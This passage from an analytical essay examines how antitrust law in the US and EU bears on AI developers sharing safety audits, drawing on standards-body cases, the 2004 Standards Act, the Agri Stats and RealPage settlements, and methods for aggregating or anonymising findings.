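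Hua and Belfield regard a third-party auditor as much less risky if it operates independently of the developers that fund it, offers audits to every developer, and passes on sensitive information only in "sanitised" (aggregated or anonymised) form. An auditor that passed companies' secrets to their competitors unchanged would not reduce the risk. The requirement to offer audits to every developer concerns the exclusion of competitors more than the exchange of information, and excluding competitors is mainly a legal risk for the industry body itself.

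Hua and Belfield had in mind the Partnership on AI as the auditor, a non-profit whose members include campaign groups and universities as well as technology companies. A body that belonged only to frontier developers would find it harder to show that it was independent. Hua and Belfield note that when a trade association distributes sensitive information, EU law treats this as an exchange between the members themselves, so the authorities would have little need to show that the association acted as a hub between them.

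Felstead considers Alaga and Schuett's "mutual auditor", which is legally riskier than an ordinary audit because one developer's failed test reduces its competitors' output. Felstead thinks that a court might see this as a coordinated restriction, but that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue that the court should apply the rule of reason.

That argument seems reasonable, but relying on it would be risky. The developers would sign separate contracts with the auditor, yet few would promise to pause for a competitor's failure unless the competitor had promised the same. The contracts would therefore be much of the evidence for a rim (an agreement among the developers themselves), as the toymakers' conditional promises were. The safety purpose might persuade a judge to consider the agreement's effects, but the six developers would still be pausing jointly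 rather than independently.

How much weight American courts would give to safety is also uncertain. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public. Developers could still argue that an audit improves their products and helps customers compare them. They would have more trouble arguing that customers are better off if developers stop racing, even if that is true.

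EU law may be slightly more open to safety arguments. Hua and Belfield cite a 1994 decision in which the Commission approved a joint venture in car glass partly because the new glass would make drivers safer. But developers would need convincing evidence that their cooperation improved safety, and a reduced risk of catastrophe is harder to measure than the strength of car glass.

Legal uncertainty can discourage useful work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. US agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left developers with less official guidance.

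### An accidental leak

The audit firm and its clients probably did not break competition law when the firm revealed its biologists' availability. The firm did not realise that its timetable disclosed A's release date, and B only inferred the date from it.

American law requires an agreement, and a court would find none here. B is allowed to respond to what it believes about a competitor, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat unspoken coordination between a few large companies as an agreement. The first part of the British test is not met because A did not intend the firm to pass anything on. Under EU law, there was no common aim for the firm to support, and A would be responsible only if it could have foreseen the leak and accepted the risk.

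The most important facts are therefore what A expected and what it did after it found out. If A complained and the firm changed how it scheduled its work, A would be in a strong position. If the firm had revealed dates in the same way three times before and A had kept hiring it without objecting, a regulator could argue that A accepted this. The argument would be more believable if A had also been learning B's dates.

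Competition law can do little for customers who pay more because of an honest mistake, so these customers depend on the firm's own rules to prevent such mistakes.

### A deliberate tip

Now suppose the lead auditor tells a friend at B that A will release its model on 22 March. The auditor's misconduct does not establish that A and B have coordinated, because A wanted to keep the date secret and is the victim. The obvious claims would be for breach of contract and theft of trade secrets.

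The case would be different if A had asked the auditor to mention the date. A might do so to get B to delay its own release, so that neither had to cut prices. If B understood why it was being told and changed its plans, the facts would closely match the three stages of the British test. In the EU, A and B could be liable for a concerted practice, and the auditor could be liable for knowingly helping them. An American court would look for evidence that B had accepted an invitation to coordinate, such as a reply through the auditor or a delay that made no sense for B acting alone.

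A might also have said nothing but known that the auditor routinely told clients about one another. If A stayed with the auditor because it liked hearing about B, each company would be supplying information and expecting some in return. That resembles the exchange of box prices in *Container*, except that the information would pass through an auditor instead of over the telephone.

If A is innocent, it is less clear whether the EU could punish B and the auditor on their own. In *AC-Treuhand*, the Court noted that an agreement can restrict competition even if it affects only one party's commercial conduct. The Commission could argue that the auditor and B had such an agreement, for example if B paid for regular tips. But AC-Treuhand was helping an existing cartel, and here A and B would not have formed one.

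Whatever A knew, B would be wise to tell the auditor in writing that it does not want the information, keep it away from the people who set prices and release dates, and take legal advice on whether to report the call. Records showing that B had already chosen its own date would also help.

### Members who want to align their releases

An industry body would face the greatest legal risk if its members asked for comparisons in order to coordinate. Suppose six developers ask the body that audits them for a monthly chart of how close each company's next model is to release. At the next board meeting, several directors remark that nobody benefits from launching in the same week. The developers then space their releases a month apart.

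The members sit on the same board and made the request together, so a regulator would not have to infer an agreement among them (the "rim") from six separate contracts. In the United States, the chart would be evidence of an agreement to limit when products reach the market, which a court might condemn automatically. In the EU, the members would be sharing future commercial strategy with the body's knowing help. Removing the companies' names from the chart would make little difference if the members all used it to avoid one another's dates.

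A developer that attended the meeting but said nothing would also be at risk. When others reach an anti-competitive agreement at a meeting, EU courts treat silent attendance as a sign of participation, because it encourages the others and makes the agreement harder to discover. The developer would need to object clearly and then set its own release date.

The members might have a better reason for wanting the chart. If the body has only one team of biologists, six simultaneous launches could lead to rushed tests. But the members don't need to know one another's dates to schedule the tests. Each could privately tell the body's scheduler when it needs the team, and the scheduler could offer it a slot without saying who has the others. The members could also pay for a second team, which would let them all release models when they liked.

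## What legal risk does the industry body itself run, and what protection can it get?

An industry body can break competition law if its standards or audits unfairly keep a company out of the market, even if it shares no confidential information. A small developer that fails an audit may lose customers, insurance and government contracts. If its competitors wrote the test or judged the result, it may suspect that they cared more about limiting competition than about safety. In the United States, it can sue both the competitors and the body.

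### The boiler code

The leading case is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court held a standards body liable for what two of its volunteers had done. The society (ASME), a non-profit, had over 90,000 members, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Then a competitor, Hydrolevel, introduced a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer.

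John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as was their routine, and he wrote the reply. He avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery.

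According to the reply, the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. In fact, a device with a delay could be safe if it sat high enough above the minimum water level. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME clarified in 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but Hydrolevel still struggled to find buyers and eventually sold nearly all its assets for salvage value.

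ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor intended to gain from it. The Court held it liable anyway, because Hardin had appeared to speak for ASME and the reply did damage because it had ASME's reputation behind it. The Court reasoned that a body liable only for conduct it had approved would have an incentive to learn as little as possible about what its committees did. Three dissenting justices pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and thought it unfair that one fraudulent answer could cripple the organisation.

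The dissenters had a point about the size of the penalty, but ASME could have prevented the fraud with little effort. An AI body will also have to interpret its standards. Someone might ask whether a model that anyone can download can satisfy a rule about monitoring users, and the committee member who drafts the answer might work for a company that sells only closed models. The body should give the question to someone without a stake in the answer, have a second person check the reasoning, and let affected developers appeal.

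Precautions like these also help if the body is sued, because the Court criticised ASME for having no "meaningful safeguards". The Court did not decide whether a body would be liable for a good-faith interpretation that safety considerations reasonably supported. A body that refuses to certify a dangerous model and can show its evidence therefore has a much stronger defence than ASME had.

### A packed meeting

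Competitors can also take over a standards body by outvoting everyone else. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing. In 1980 a maker of plastic tubing asked the association to approve its product as well. A panel of experts agreed, and the proposal then needed only to pass a vote at the annual meeting.

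The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, and spent over $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including the wife of one of its sales directors. Group leaders told the recruits how to vote by walkie-talkie and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

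The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them. A jury nevertheless found that Allied had unreasonably restrained trade, and awarded the plastic company $3.8 million, which American antitrust law triples. Allied argued that because governments would adopt the code, it had been lobbying, which US law protects even when companies want to harm their competitors. The Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that companies may lobby governments together and present evidence to a standards body, but may not stack the body with voters who share their financial interest.

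The defendant in this case was a member, not the association. But the Court said that a body cannot make its members' conduct lawful by adopting rules that fail to prevent bias. So if the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could outvote everyone else on a standard that hurt open-weight developers, it would be little help to say that they had followed the voting procedure.

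A body that enforces its standard takes a greater legal risk than one that only publishes it, because the Supreme Court has noted that joint efforts to enforce private standards face stricter scrutiny. The Court cited *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), in which a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval and that gas companies would not supply gas for burners without one. The Court had let that case proceed. The equivalent in AI would be an agreement among cloud companies not to host any model without the Authority's certificate. This is plausible because Google, which also develops AI models, runs one of the largest clouds. Each cloud company should decide for itself which certificates to require.

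### Why a safety motive is not enough

The jury in *Allied Tube* accepted that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic tubing was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, because the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a fire. Allied lost anyway, because a company can sincerely believe that a rival's product is dangerous and still use unlawful means to keep it off the market.

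The Supreme Court had dealt with a more ambitious safety argument ten years earlier, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as protecting the public. The lower courts refused to consider this defence, and the engineers' society quotes the appeals court as calling the ban illegal "without regard to claimed or possible benefits".

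The US Supreme Court agreed that the ban was unlawful. It called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was bad in its case. But the Court accepted that a profession's ethical rules may sometimes promote competition, and that courts can weigh such rules under the rule of reason.

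An AI body should therefore defend its audits as helping competition, because they let careful developers win customers. If it argued that competition makes developers reckless, the main reason people give for slowing AI development, it would have to make that argument to Congress.

### The 2004 Act

After *Hydrolevel*, a standards body could owe triple damages for a scheme it knew nothing about. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, now part of Title 15 of the US Code, reduced this risk.

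The Act protects organisations that develop "voluntary consensus standards" through procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. According to Congress's findings, balance means that no single group of interested people can dominate. The planned Authority would struggle to meet this test if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled its board. It would have a much better chance if open-weight developers, customers and independent researchers could vote on standards and appeal against them.

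The Act covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, and "using such standard in conformity assessment activities", which means checking whether something meets the standard. The Act should therefore cover a body that audits developers against its own consensus standard. It probably does not cover every AI audit, because auditors under the White House Accord assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended, not whether they meet a consensus standard.

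A qualifying body gets three kinds of protection:

- Courts cannot condemn its standards work automatically. They have to apply the rule of reason and consider the effects on competition.
- If it has notified the government of the work, it owes only actual damages, with interest and legal costs, instead of triple damages. This also applies to similar claims under state law.
- If it wins, it can recover its legal fees from a claimant whose case was frivolous or in bad faith.

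The first protection is automatic, but to get the second, the body must notify the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The government then publishes a notice. A body that starts with standards and later adds audits should file again, because its first notification may not cover the audits.

These protections reduce a body's liability but do not remove it. Suppose a body wrongly refuses to certify a small developer's model, and the developer proves that it lost $40 million as a result. A court would normally triple this to $120 million. A body that had filed in time would owe $40 million plus interest and costs, which could still bankrupt it. The government could also still sue to stop the conduct.

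A member that had rigged the decision could owe the full $120 million, because the Act does not protect companies that take part in standards work. It also does not protect their employees unless they work full time for the standards body, so engineers whom developers lend to a committee part-time would be unprotected too. The law firm Venable's *New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004) reports criticism that the Act does not go far enough for this reason.

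Congress had a sensible reason for the distinction. It found that standards bodies do not stand to gain from antitrust violations and generally have little money to defend themselves, yet plaintiffs could name them as co-defendants even where a court was unlikely to hold them liable. McDonnell & Miller, by contrast, had a great deal to gain. But these findings do not describe well a body that a few rich developers own and govern. To get the sympathy Congress had for standards bodies, the Authority will need to be more independent than its founders' current plans suggest.

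The Act's protection also excludes agreements to fix prices or divide markets, and exchanges among competitors of information about costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution that is not "reasonably required" for developing the standard or checking compliance. An auditor may need to know what a developer spends on computing power, but the developer's rivals don't. The Act would very likely not protect sharing a chart of members' release dates either.

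### Statements and letters from the government

An industry body that pools warnings about dangerous models may not be writing or applying a standard, so it needs other protection. The closest precedent comes from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing technical information about threats, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. According to a Mondaq article, this is a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, but it does not settle whether companies can coordinate on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

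Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Felstead quotes its antitrust exemption, which let private companies exchange information about cyber threats and help one another deal with them. The exemption would have covered a warning that criminals were using a model to break into banks, but probably not a warning that the model could help someone make a virus that infects people. Congress originally set the law to expire in 2025, so an industry body would need to check that it is still in force before relying on it.

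A body with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department's antitrust division may respond to the plan. The FTC offers a similar advisory opinion. Either would suit a shared audit programme quite well, because the body could describe who sees which information and who makes each decision. The answer would cover only the plan as described, so members could not rely on it if they later began to see one another's results.

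In any form of guidance, an agency can say whom it intends to sue, but it cannot stop customers, competitors or state attorneys general from suing. Judges may find the agency's opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. A later administration can also change the agency's position.

In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had offered "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would presume lawful. One zone covered collaborators with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research collaborations if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for them. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped frontier developers, who together make up most of their market.

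In July 2026 the agencies were still working on a replacement, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Several antitrust experts the Chamber consulted wanted the safety zones back. One asked the agencies to clarify how they view companies that share data with the same outside vendor, a position very close to that of developers who share an auditor. By early December, the agencies did not appear to have issued new guidelines or separate guidance on AI safety.

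### The argument over a waiver

The lack of guidance became a public controversy in September 2026. In an essay calling for slower AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A few days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this work to the way airlines help one another with safety, according to NDTV Profit.

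The two companies disagree less than it seems. Lehane meant cooperation on safety, most of which is probably already lawful. Amodei also wanted developers to coordinate on how fast they improve their models, and the law firm Holland & Knight quotes him as accepting that some of this would be "legally challenging" without the government's support.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express. His response is still a good reason for an industry body not to lobby for strict rules and an exemption at the same time.

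The Justice Department was more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work, but said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He also alluded to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed legitimate safety work needs no exemption, because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

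A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create a narrow exemption for AI companies to share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to steal data. By mid-September lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill, but NDTV Profit said any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

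The bill would fill the gap that the 2015 law left for biology. But it covers information sharing, so it would not clearly protect a body that refused to certify a competitor's model, or developers that agreed to pause. Felstead describes an earlier draft by the Law Reform Institute that would exempt sharing information or assistance to deal with the risks of frontier models, while letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. This compromise is attractive because companies could share an urgent warning without fear of damages, and the government could still intervene if they abused the exemption.

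The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The plaintiffs will need to show that the companies made an agreement, and several executives endorsing the same essay is weak evidence of one. But a lawsuit can be expensive even for a defendant who wins, and no statement from the Justice Department could have prevented this one. An industry body should expect plaintiffs to ask for its minutes and emails, and should make sure that nobody uses its meetings to discuss slowing down.

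In November the Chamber asked its experts whether safety cooperation needs special protection. Most of those it quoted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance, including prompt business review letters. One thought a standards body might be able to deal with safety concerns under existing law. Another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A third, citing *Professional Engineers*, doubted that agencies could weigh safety against harm to competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names or totals, so they are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

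### Checking safety or agreeing to slow down

The legal risk of safety cooperation depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. An audit can leave every developer free to decide what to build and when to sell it. An agreement to slow down takes away some of that freedom, and an American court might condemn it automatically as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second much more favourably.

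Felstead sees little antitrust risk when a developer voluntarily pauses on its own, because a violation would require an agreement, and no risk when the law mandates the pause. The risk arises when developers promise one another to stop. Even if a body could present a joint pause as part of a consensus standard, the 2004 Act would protect only the body, and the companies that stopped work would remain fully liable. A related protection for joint research ventures does cover the companies involved, but it expressly excludes most restrictions on production. Felstead suggests amending this protection to allow temporary pauses in response to specific dangers.

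Some audit rules fall between these two cases. For example, a standard might require a developer to fix a dangerous fault in its model before it can get a certificate. The developer may delay the model, but only because of that fault, and it could still release the model uncertified. Such a rule should carry fairly little legal risk if the test is objective. The risk grows if members promise never to release an uncertified model, and grows further if one developer's failure holds up the others.

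Audit timing can have the same effect without anyone intending it. If the body examines models only in March and September, its members will tend to release them in the same two months, and a plaintiff could argue that they agreed to do so. Auditing each model when its developer is ready would cost more but avoid the problem.

### Open standards in the EU

EU law favours openness much as the 2004 Act does, but through guidelines instead of a special statute. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard will not normally restrict competition if anyone affected can take part in writing the standard, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Commission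 would look at its actual effects.

Unlike the 2004 Act, this approach can help the participating companies as well as the standards body, because an agreement that does not restrict competition is lawful for everyone who joins it. But the guidelines do not protect companies that use a standard to shut out a competitor. In one of their examples, established producers conspire to keep a new technology out of an existing standard, which is very close to what the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*.

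Under the guidelines, letting only certain organisations test compliance may also restrict competition, although the need to recover large start-up costs can justify this temporarily. If the Authority wanted to operate in Europe, it would be wise to accept any auditor that met its published requirements, including one that had never worked for its founders.

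## When are aggregated or anonymised findings enough?

An industry body can avoid much of this legal risk by aggregating or anonymising its members' results before any competitor reads them. Aggregation combines several companies' data so that only totals, averages or ranges appear. Anonymisation removes names and other identifying details. Both suit readers who want to know about the industry in general, but they are of little use to someone making a decision about one company. Because there are so few frontier developers, a competitor may also be able to work out one company's results from either.

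### Who needs a name?

Readers of audit findings differ in whether they need to know which company a finding is about, and in how much technical detail they need.

| Use | Company's name | Technical detail |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on trends | Not needed | Little |
| Revising a standard | Not needed | Which requirements companies fail, and why |
| Lessons from incidents | Not needed | How the failure happened and how to prevent it |
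| The company's own repairs | Needed | Everything the auditor found |
| A regulator's action | Needed | Enough evidence to prove a breach |
| A customer's choice | Needed | The result and what the audit covered |
| A decision to release a model | Needed, with the exact version | Full results for that model and its safeguards |

A committee revising a standard for filters might learn that four of six developers failed the requirement on long documents because the wording was ambiguous. It can fix the wording without knowing which four failed. A bank choosing between two models needs the names, but it doesn't need the exact request that got past a filter. IATA similarly publishes a list of the airlines that passed and keeps the findings private.

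The body can keep a named finding confidential, but it should not offer a combined report as a substitute. Suppose five developers' filters each let through 1% of dangerous requests and a sixth developer's lets through 31%. The average is 6%, which matches none of them and hides the only one that needs urgent attention.

Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of how many AI audits take place and how good they are. This analysis could use combined findings without naming the developers, but it would help to name the auditors so that people could avoid careless ones. However, naming an auditor with only one known client would also identify that client.

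### The old American safety zone

The safety of a combined figure depends on how many companies contributed to it, how much of it comes from the largest one, how old the data are, how finely the compiler breaks them down, and who the compiler is. For nearly three decades American companies had official numbers for some of these tests. In a policy statement on health care, the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge surveys of prices or wages among competing hospitals and other providers, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if they met these conditions:

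- An outsider managed the survey. This could be a purchaser, a government agency, a consultant, a university or a trade association.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- The results were combined enough that no recipient could identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

Because of the last condition, a survey could meet every numerical threshold and still fall outside the safety zone. Such a survey was not automatically illegal, but the agencies considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive. An AI trade association or standards body should be just as wary of sharing developers' future release dates, even as an average across many developers.

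Lawyers relied on the zone well beyond health care, according to an antitrust expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted. But the Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, explained that the zone dated from a time when companies shared information "in manila envelopes and through fax machines", according to American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements*. The department did not plan a replacement and pointed companies to its recent enforcement cases, the National Law Review reported.

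Mekki had a point, because a computer can compare thousands of figures across many reports. Combining data from five contributors therefore no longer hides each one's figures as well as it did when reports were on paper. But the withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, and the old conditions are still a sensible minimum. A body that meets them has a decent argument that its statistics are harmless, though the government has not promised to accept that argument.

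The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors take a similar approach without fixed numbers. They treat combined data as less risky when it is hard to recognise individual companies in it, and old data as less risky when it no longer indicates what a company will do next. How soon that happens depends on the market, so the one-year rule of thumb that EU authorities have often used is not a guarantee. The guidelines also warn that even combined data can help companies notice that one of them has started to compete harder if the market is very concentrated and stable, though frontier AI is concentrated but not very stable.

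### How meat companies identified their rivals

The US government's 2023 lawsuit against Agri Stats shows how badly anonymity can fail. The Indiana firm collected data from nearly all the large American processors of chicken, pork and turkey, and sold them reports comparing their prices, costs and output.

The case is especially relevant here because Agri Stats audited the figures. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) lists reliability among the features that make an information exchange more dangerous, since competitors can act more confidently on numbers that a trusted outsider has checked. Better audits by an AI body would likewise let rivals rely more on its figures.

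Many of Agri Stats' reports gave separate figures for each plant, with a line number in place of its name. But the government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc.; Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), describes several ways in which processors identified the plants. Agri Stats listed the participating companies and plants at the front of each report, so readers only had to match names to lines. People in the industry could recognise a plant by some unusual feature of its operations or products. Once they had identified it in one report, they could often find it in others by looking for the same number, because Agri Stats gave some figures to four decimal places.

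Identifying competitors became routine work for processors. Tyson held regular meetings for what it called the "naming process", and a Mountaire employee considered identifying competitors part of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted of being able to identify the companies in one ranking "with 100% certainty". The government alleged that processors had told Agri Stats about the practice and that Agri Stats did nothing to stop it.

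Agri Stats' own staff could also undo the anonymity. When Cargill asked about complaints that its ground turkey was too expensive, its Agri Stats account manager replied with the differences between Cargill's prices and other suppliers' prices at particular supermarket chains. An AI trade association or standards body could likewise write an anonymous report and then undo the anonymity when a developer asked what the report meant.

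Rivals may be even easier to identify in AI, because developers publish detailed test results when they release a model. Suppose an anonymised table shows that "Developer 4" scored 61.37% on a benchmark and reported three incidents late. If one company's release document gives its score as 61.4%, readers can guess that it is Developer 4 and connect it to the late reports. To prevent this, the body should leave out figures that companies publish elsewhere, round the rest, and give each developer a different code in each table.

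Findings that name no company can sometimes still reduce competition. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to increase chicken production, because information from Agri Stats showed that nobody else was going to. One indicator was the number of breeder chicks on farms, which predicts the supply of chicken about six months later. An AI industry body could cause the same problem by reporting that none of its members had begun a very large training run, because each member would then know that it could wait without falling behind the others.

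Marc Rysman, the government's economic expert, estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% after Agri Stats stopped reporting on those markets. The case settled just before trial, so no court tested these estimates, and Agri Stats denied breaking the law. The most harmful reports also concerned prices, so the estimates are weak evidence of the likely effect of sharing safety findings.

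### What Agri Stats may still publish

Under the settlement, Agri Stats must stop selling its price reports. Most of its other reports can no longer give figures for a single company or plant, list or rank the participants, or show how many contributed. If a report covers at least half of American sales in its segment, each total or average needs data from at least three processors, none of which may account for more than 70%. The data must be 45 days old on average, and any production decision they reflect must be at least 90 days old. Agri Stats must also offer most of its reports to anyone in the United States, so that supermarkets and restaurants can see the same information as their suppliers.

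The settlement's three-contributor minimum and 70% limit are much laxer than the old zone's five and 25%. An AI body would be mistaken to treat them as a new safe harbour, because they apply to one company and come with a ban on its price reports, a government-selected monitor and the other restrictions. The settlement is stricter on prices. Agri Stats' subsidiary EMI, which sells price reports that anyone can buy, can normally add a new product category only if at least five processors make the product and none has more than 50% of sales.

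Agri Stats may also tell a processor which quarter of the field it falls into, and publish the average for each quarter that contains at least three plants. That works when there are dozens of plants. Among six AI developers, a quarter is one or two companies, so telling a developer it is in the bottom quarter comes close to giving its rank. The body would need at least twelve developers to have three in every quarter.

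A federal court gave the Agri Stats settlement final approval in September 2026 (Clough, 2026, *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement*). Some critics had thought it far too weak. One antitrust lawyer in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* argued that opening the reports to buyers would legalise price-fixing as long as the giant retailers could take part. The objection is somewhat persuasive for prices but less so for safety findings, because customers could use those to demand better products.

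### Advice that draws on rivals' data

The government's case against RealPage concerned its software, which recommends rents to landlords. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the software used confidential information about competing landlords' leases, renewals and occupancy. A landlord could benefit from rivals' figures without seeing them, because the recommended rent took those figures into account.

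Under the settlement, the software generally cannot use other owners' non-public data when it recommends a rent. RealPage can train its models on such data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from an active lease. The existing models cannot distinguish between places within a state, and RealPage cannot use such data to train future models that distinguish between places within the country.

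The department chose the age limit partly because most American leases last 12 months, whereas for chicken it accepted an average of 45 days. It also noted in the Agri Stats case that information several months old can still be current if companies renew their contracts only once a year. For frontier AI, a reasonable starting point would be the time between a developer's major releases, since test results for a model that has been replaced reveal much less than results for one still in training.

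There are a few exceptions. If an owner lacks two years of suitable data, for example, RealPage can use another owner's data from a different metropolitan area. In its *Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked the Justice Department how much owner-entered data the software could still use in its recommendations, and how this fitted the department's principles.

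A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active (WSOC-TV, *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*). RealPage argued that the federal deal left the states with nothing to sue over, but the states disagreed (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October another judge approved about $360 million in settlements between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

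An AI body could run into the same problem with its own software. If it trained an AI assistant on all its confidential audit files and then asked how one developer should repair a filter, the answer might contain a rival's method even though nobody had opened the rival's file. A sensible rule, suggested by RealPage's settlement, is that the assistant can learn general lessons from old audits but should see only the current developer's files when it gives advice. The body would also need to remove trade secrets from the old files first, because AI models can memorise parts of their training data.

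### Three developers and an average

Even an average can reveal information about an individual company when few companies contribute. Suppose developers A, B and C report 10, 20 and 60 safety incidents in a year, and the body that audits them publishes only the mean, 30.

Everyone knows that three developers took part, so they can work out that the total is 90 incidents. A subtracts its own 10 and learns that B and C had 80 between them. If B has already published its figure of 20, A also knows that C had 60.

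The developers can learn a lot about each other's figures even if B has published nothing. C knows that A and B had 30 incidents between them, so neither can have had more than 30. B knows that A and C had 70, and if it suspects that A had very few, it will guess that C had nearly 70, which is only about 17% above the true figure. Before statistical offices publish data about businesses, they check how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contributor's figure. An office that wanted a margin of at least 20% would withhold this average.

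The average would still pass the contributor test in the Agri Stats settlement, because it has three contributors and C accounts for 67% of the incidents, just under the 70% limit.

Any figure from only three companies would fail the old health-care test, which allowed no company to account for more than 25% of a statistic. The largest of three shares is always at least a third, so the three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could never publish a statistic about themselves alone that met this limit. Four companies could meet it only by contributing exactly equal amounts, and the test required at least five companies anyway.

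Adding members helps only if they have enough incidents to report. For C's 60 incidents to make up no more than 25% of the total, the total would have to be at least 240, so three new members would need to report at least 150 between them, with none reporting more than a quarter of the total. If they reported five each, C would still account for 57%.

Recalculating an old average to include a new member can also reveal that member's figure. Suppose developer D joins three others, and the body recalculates the same year's average for all four. If the mean number of incidents falls from 30 to 25, the total has risen from 90 to 100, and anyone with the first report can work out that D had 10. The body can avoid this by never reissuing an old figure for a different group of companies.

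### Can the body make its numbers safe?

One remedy is to publish a range instead of an average. If the body said only that there were between 51 and 100 incidents in total, A would learn that B and C together had between 41 and 90. But readers would no longer see most of the trend. The total could rise from 55 to 95 without changing the published range, while a rise from 100 to 101 would look like a serious deterioration.

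Delaying publication makes it less useful to identify a company, though no harder. C's competitors could do little with the number of incidents it had two years ago. But other developers need to hear about a dangerous flaw within days, so the body could send a warning at once, without names or numbers, and publish the statistics later. Some material stays dangerous for much longer, such as a method of getting past filters that still works on models people use.

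The body could also describe its findings in words instead of numbers. A report that "more than one developer's filters failed on long documents" gives a standards committee most of what it needs while revealing very little to rivals. This is probably the best choice for a small group. However, readers can't tell how serious the problem is and have to trust the body's choice of words. A specific detail can also identify a company as surely as a number can, for instance if the failure involved a feature that only one developer sells.

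Adding more contributors would make it harder to work out one company's figures from the average, if the new contributors were large enough, but it could also change what the average means. A small developer with few users will probably have few incidents. If ten such companies joined, the average would fall sharply even if no frontier developer had become safer.

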